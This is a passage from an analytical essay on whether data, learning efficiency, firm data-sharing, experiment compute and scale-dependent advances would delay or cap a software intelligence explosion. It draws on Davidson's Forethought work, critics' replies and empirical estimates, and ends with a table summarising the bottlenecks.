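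A lack of records of a job doesn't show that an AI couldn't learn it, since people also start jobs without having seen anyone do them. A first-time company founder begins with general knowledge and learns from the first customers, and a sufficiently good AI learner could do the same once somebody gave it the job. Without records, the AI wouldn't be an expert on its first day, but only a poor learner would need huge numbers of recordings to become one.

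Reed anticipates this reply. He doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could develop such a learner, because they would lack a varied set of real problems for comparing learning methods. Most of his case depends on this doubt, since an AI that learned as well as people could collect the missing data itself.

### Whether a learning method carries over

In his Forethought essay on data, Davidson replies that a learning method can carry over to new tasks even when a trained network can't, as AlphaZero's method did from chess to Go. He also notes that the human brain's way of learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to learn string theory.

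AI companies could also test for transfer deliberately, which evolution never did. Davidson suggests developing a learning method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on very different digital tasks, such as playing *World of Warcraft* or using specialised accounting software and confusing government computer systems. Researchers would revise the method until it worked on tasks they hadn't designed it for, then check it on a few real jobs.

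Testing how quickly a method learns unfamiliar tasks is a good answer to the claim that nobody could compare learning methods without using AI throughout the economy. If a method learns unfamiliar accounting software as quickly as a new employee does, it probably hasn't just exploited the test. But if researchers keep choosing methods by their results on the same tasks, they may end up with methods that suit those tasks in particular, so they would need a steady supply of new ones.

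A harder problem is that most digital tasks give quick and fairly clear results. This may be why the same models improved with practice on *EdgeBench* in July 2026 but not at Epoch AI's board game, where the feedback was less clear. Those models were already trained and were learning in context, so the comparison doesn't directly test Davidson's claim about training methods. Still, a company that selects training methods using tasks with quick scores could easily end up with one that learns badly from slow and ambiguous results.

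Evolution is also a less favourable example than it looks because, as Reed points out, it tested brains on real problems, including dealing with other people. But AI companies do real work too, and Reed acknowledges that they can learn from their own coding and from some of their own marketing, communications and legal work. A learning method that improved at all of these would have passed a much broader test than the isolated data centre in his argument allows.

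### A thousand recorded workers

Davidson thinks a company could collect the missing data quickly once it has a good learning method. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras. After four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

If a person takes three years to learn the job, those recordings contain about 100 times as much experience as a person needs. The plan could therefore work long before AI reaches rate parity. An AI that needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person would need recordings of about 9,000 workers over the same four months.

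The cost seems manageable. Recording a thousand kinds of job would take a million people, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing power.

But the 300 years of experience are spread across 1,000 people, and no recording lasts more than four months. The AI would therefore see some year-long projects begin and others end, but none from start to finish. It might watch a manager hire someone and never find out how the new employee did. *Data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that the scarcity of data on projects lasting months could delay AGI by years or even decades. Old emails and company records could fill some of the gap, though they leave out much of what people saw and said.

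Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the AI's questions, he would expect the first attempt to use the recordings to fail. Developers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data, and such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, also sees limits on training data. His company builds practice environments for AI companies, and he told Transformer that this work depends on scarce experts and that a company that rushes it will "just produce slop". According to the article, recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

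Robotics offers an early test of whether companies can collect and use enough human experience. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, reports that one company trained its robots on more than a million hours of human video. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 500 years, more than Davidson's plan would collect for any one job. Another company turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data in a form robots could use. Lorica stresses that all these systems needed a lot of processing to make human experience usable. Companies can evidently collect enough hours, but learning how to use them may take much longer than four months.

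Most of these difficulties come from present training methods, whereas Davidson's plan begins after AI has found much better ones. A good apprentice can learn without anyone labelling the master's movements, and an AI trained with better methods might too. Davidson accepts that some work would still take longer, such as a job that only one person does, because the AI would have to shadow that person.

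### Firms that refuse to share

Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. A firm's private knowledge may be its main advantage, and an AI trained on it could later serve the firm's competitors. Companies that sell AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data.

He suggests that AI companies could pay firms enough to get their data. If the data is worth far more to the whole economy than to the firm, an AI company could offer more than the firm's entire expected profit, perhaps in its own shares.

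A footnote in Forethought's newsletter version of the essay gives an example of how even a generous offer might fail. Three firms in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the firm that held out can demand $4 of that because everyone else needs its data. Each firm would rather hold out for $4 than accept an equal share of $3. No two firms would sell without the third, because they would earn $1 between them instead of $2. The industry could therefore miss out on a deal that would triple its profits. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

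He finds exclusive deals more convincing. An AI company could train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. This protects the firm's advantage but leaves the model with much less data. An insurer with 50 claims handlers could supply about 17 years of experience in four months, compared with 300 years from pooling. The AI would therefore have to learn much more efficiently than one trained on a whole industry's recordings.

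Employees may also refuse to help train their replacements, and privacy law could delay the use of customers' data. Davidson expects competition to overcome most resistance, because once one firm has automated its work, its rivals will struggle to avoid doing the same. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. His estimate seems optimistic given the problems with recordings. His argument about competition also doesn't cover tax offices, armies or public hospitals, which no competitor can put out of business.

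AI companies could avoid negotiating by entering other industries themselves. Reed imagines an AI company building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would take a lot of money and time, so he thinks the real economy would still determine how fast AI advances.

### Research beyond what people have written

Davidson's plan depends on AI first doing the research that leads to a better learning method. He concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay that research. There is plenty of code to learn from but far less material showing good judgement about which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning keeps producing narrow skills, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research.

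Davidson expects that once AI can do the research, it will have trouble learning to use the new methods it invents. It will have reached the level of human researchers by studying millions of posts and billions of lines of code about existing methods, but no such material will exist for a new method as important as the transformer. A person might understand the method from a few papers, but an AI with poor sample efficiency would need a large and varied collection of explanations, examples and exercises, which it would have to produce itself. It could therefore fall behind people at using new methods even if it matches them at using existing ones.

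Davidson calls the extra work a "paradigm tax". People would have to do some of this work too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a brand-new technique. He thinks AI will eventually be much better than people at mastering new methods, because it can read everything about them and practise with thousands of copies at once.

He also expects the quality of training data to become harder to improve. Companies can now filter out bad text and pay experts for good examples. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best experts, they can no longer provide better examples than it can. AI would have to make them by thinking for longer about each problem or by practising on problems whose answers it can check. It already does this in mathematics and programming, but the extra thinking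 uses chips that researchers also need for experiments.

Davidson argues that these slowdowns would delay acceleration without preventing it. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and another month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50 per cent longer, they last six months and one and a half months. The second step still takes a quarter as long as the first, so progress speeds up by the same proportion, but from a slower start.

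The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the handicap stays the same at every step. On Forethought's median estimates, each doubling of software quality initially takes 97 per cent as long as the one before. If the handicap made each successive doubling 5 per cent harder, each would take about 2 per cent longer than the last, and progress would slow. On Chan and colleagues' estimate of 76 per cent, the handicap would have to grow by more than 30 per cent with each doubling to stop progress from accelerating.

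The handicap could well grow at first. An AI's first major invention might be a modified transformer, so most human writing about transformers would still be useful, but its fifth might have almost nothing in common with them. However, each improvement in sample efficiency makes the lack of human writing matter less, and Davidson expects AI to eliminate the handicap completely during the explosion.

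The difficulty of improving data might also be less of a problem than he fears. In many fields, companies already use data close to the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the difficulty probably has little effect. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches that level, recent trends already include some of the slowdown, and progress might even speed up once AI surpasses the best experts.

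Davidson would be surprised if these slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgement he doesn't derive from a model. One reader of the Forethought essay suggested that acceleration on a fixed stock of chips might be impossible until AI has roughly human sample efficiency, because researchers have to keep updating their sense of which ideas are promising as the field changes, with only a few examples to learn from. If the reader is right, the lack of data would prevent the explosion from starting.

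Davidson answers that people would keep doing the parts of research that offer few examples to learn from. If they didn't, AI could compensate with constant checking and long periods of thought. Relying on people is plausible for a while, but it would make human researchers a bottleneck in the kind of work an AI would need to do to improve its own learning. Mid-2026 models did poorly at inventing a training method, which suggests that the problem is real, though newer models have already done better.

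### Chips for experiments

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea works without trying it, and most experiments need a lot of computing power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

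Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of research labour, all compared with today. ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, and the pace of progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

| Value of ρ | Maximum pace, compared with today |
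|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

When ρ is −1, the formula matches the one for the learner who spends half the time waiting. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy mostly imply a maximum speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, because even a limit of 30 times seems too low to him. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the unpromising ones early.

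He also points out that the economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers but not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. The group was small and judging its own profession, but its answers suggest that factory data may be a poor guide to AI research.

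In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well research labour can substitute for compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but the chips limit progress if it is below 1.

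Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, because computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. But the largest models had also grown, so an experiment of nearly that size had become more expensive relative to pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to about zero. That would mean extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

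Neither result is reliable, because they come from 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. The researchers also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate is particularly doubtful.

Davidson has a separate argument against the second estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. That's good evidence against a strict limit, but many more researchers joined the field in that decade, and their work may have hidden a weaker limit.

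Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite limited chips. Davidson calls these numbers very tentative.

A limit on the pace of research also doesn't limit how well AI can eventually learn. Research could continue at the maximum pace until AI caught up with people, though ideas would keep getting harder to find. Suppose research effort has stopped growing, the next doubling of compute efficiency takes one month, and AI has to close a 10,000-fold gap, or about thirteen doublings. Forethought's median values imply that each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, so the gap would close in less than four years. Chan and colleagues' averages imply that each would take about twice as long as the last, so closing the gap would take more than 700 years.

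Companies keep buying chips, so recent progress is a poor test of what would happen with a fixed number of chips. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

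Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's tentative 80 per cent. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

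labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

By this formula, quadrupling the computing power for research would make progress about 1.9 times as fast, even with no extra labour. Anthropic's total spending also covers training and serving customers, so nobody can apply the formula directly to You's figures. But if Tadepalli is right, a company that stopped adding chips would lose much of its recent acceleration.

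The long-run data doesn't separate the two inputs either. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that computing power and the length of tasks AI can do have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, investment in computing power also drives improvements in algorithms, so slower growth in computing power would slow algorithmic progress too. Because the model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, it is useful for estimating how much a chip shortage would delay AI, but not for deciding whether AI could accelerate without more chips.

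### Advances that need larger models

Some improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017, the paper estimates a 77-fold difference.

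Earlier research had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale and 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Most of the larger gain (88 per cent on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, both of which save more computation in larger models. The largest networks they trained had only about 29 million parameters, so the estimates for large models depend on a long extrapolation.

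If new methods follow the same pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose some of the gains that previously came from scaling up. Its AI researchers might also overlook the best ideas, because they would have to test most ideas on small models. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss what this would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

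Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some advances help only at large scale, but it describes how much a company can do with limited hardware. Despite export controls on advanced chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, then one of the leading models, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. It did so partly by building on methods such as the transformer, which other companies had already tested at great expense.

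If the stock of chips stopped growing, it would still be enormous. AI companies could keep using every method that works at the size of today's largest training runs, and would lose only the gains that need larger runs. But they couldn't run many experiments at full size, so they would have to get better at using small tests to predict what will work in large models.

Davidson concedes that this problem could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. He suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if the computation used for training stopped growing. That would halve r, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Forethought's median estimate of r, 1.2, already includes a reduction for a similar effect, so halving it would partly count the same problem twice. But a fall of just over a sixth would take it below 1.

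Even then, AI would keep improving as companies added chips, but without the rapid acceleration that the more careful supporters of the slow-learner argument expect. The date of rate parity would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres and how hard the remaining ideas were to find.

### Which bottlenecks delay overtaking and which could cap it

| Bottleneck | Effect on overtaking | What observation would show it |
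|---|---|---|
| Waiting for real-world results | Caps a single learner at a small multiple of the human rate, and delays many copies that pool their results | AI masters jobs with quick feedback but hardly improves at jobs where results take a year, even with plenty of examples |
| No records of people doing the job | Delays it until companies record the work or let AI do it | AI gets better at a job only after its developer obtains recordings or experience of that job |
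| Firms that refuse to share data | Delays it in competitive industries, and could cap it where no competitor can force a change | Firms turn down both large payments and exclusive models |
| No real problems on which to judge learning methods | Caps what isolated research can achieve | Methods that learn unfamiliar digital tasks quickly fail when companies try them on real jobs |
| No human writing about new techniques | Delays it, unless the handicap grows fast enough to stop acceleration | AI uses newly invented methods much less well than older ones of similar difficulty, and the difference grows with each new method |
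| No experts good enough to improve the data | Probably only delays it | Progress slows in fields where training data has already reached the level of the best experts |
| Too few chips for experiments | Caps the pace of research, which delays overtaking, possibly for a very long time | A company adds many more AI researchers but no chips, and its progress hardly speeds up |
| Advances that work only at larger scale | Could prevent acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, so that overtaking has to wait for more data centres | New methods bring large gains only when companies also increase the size of their training runs |
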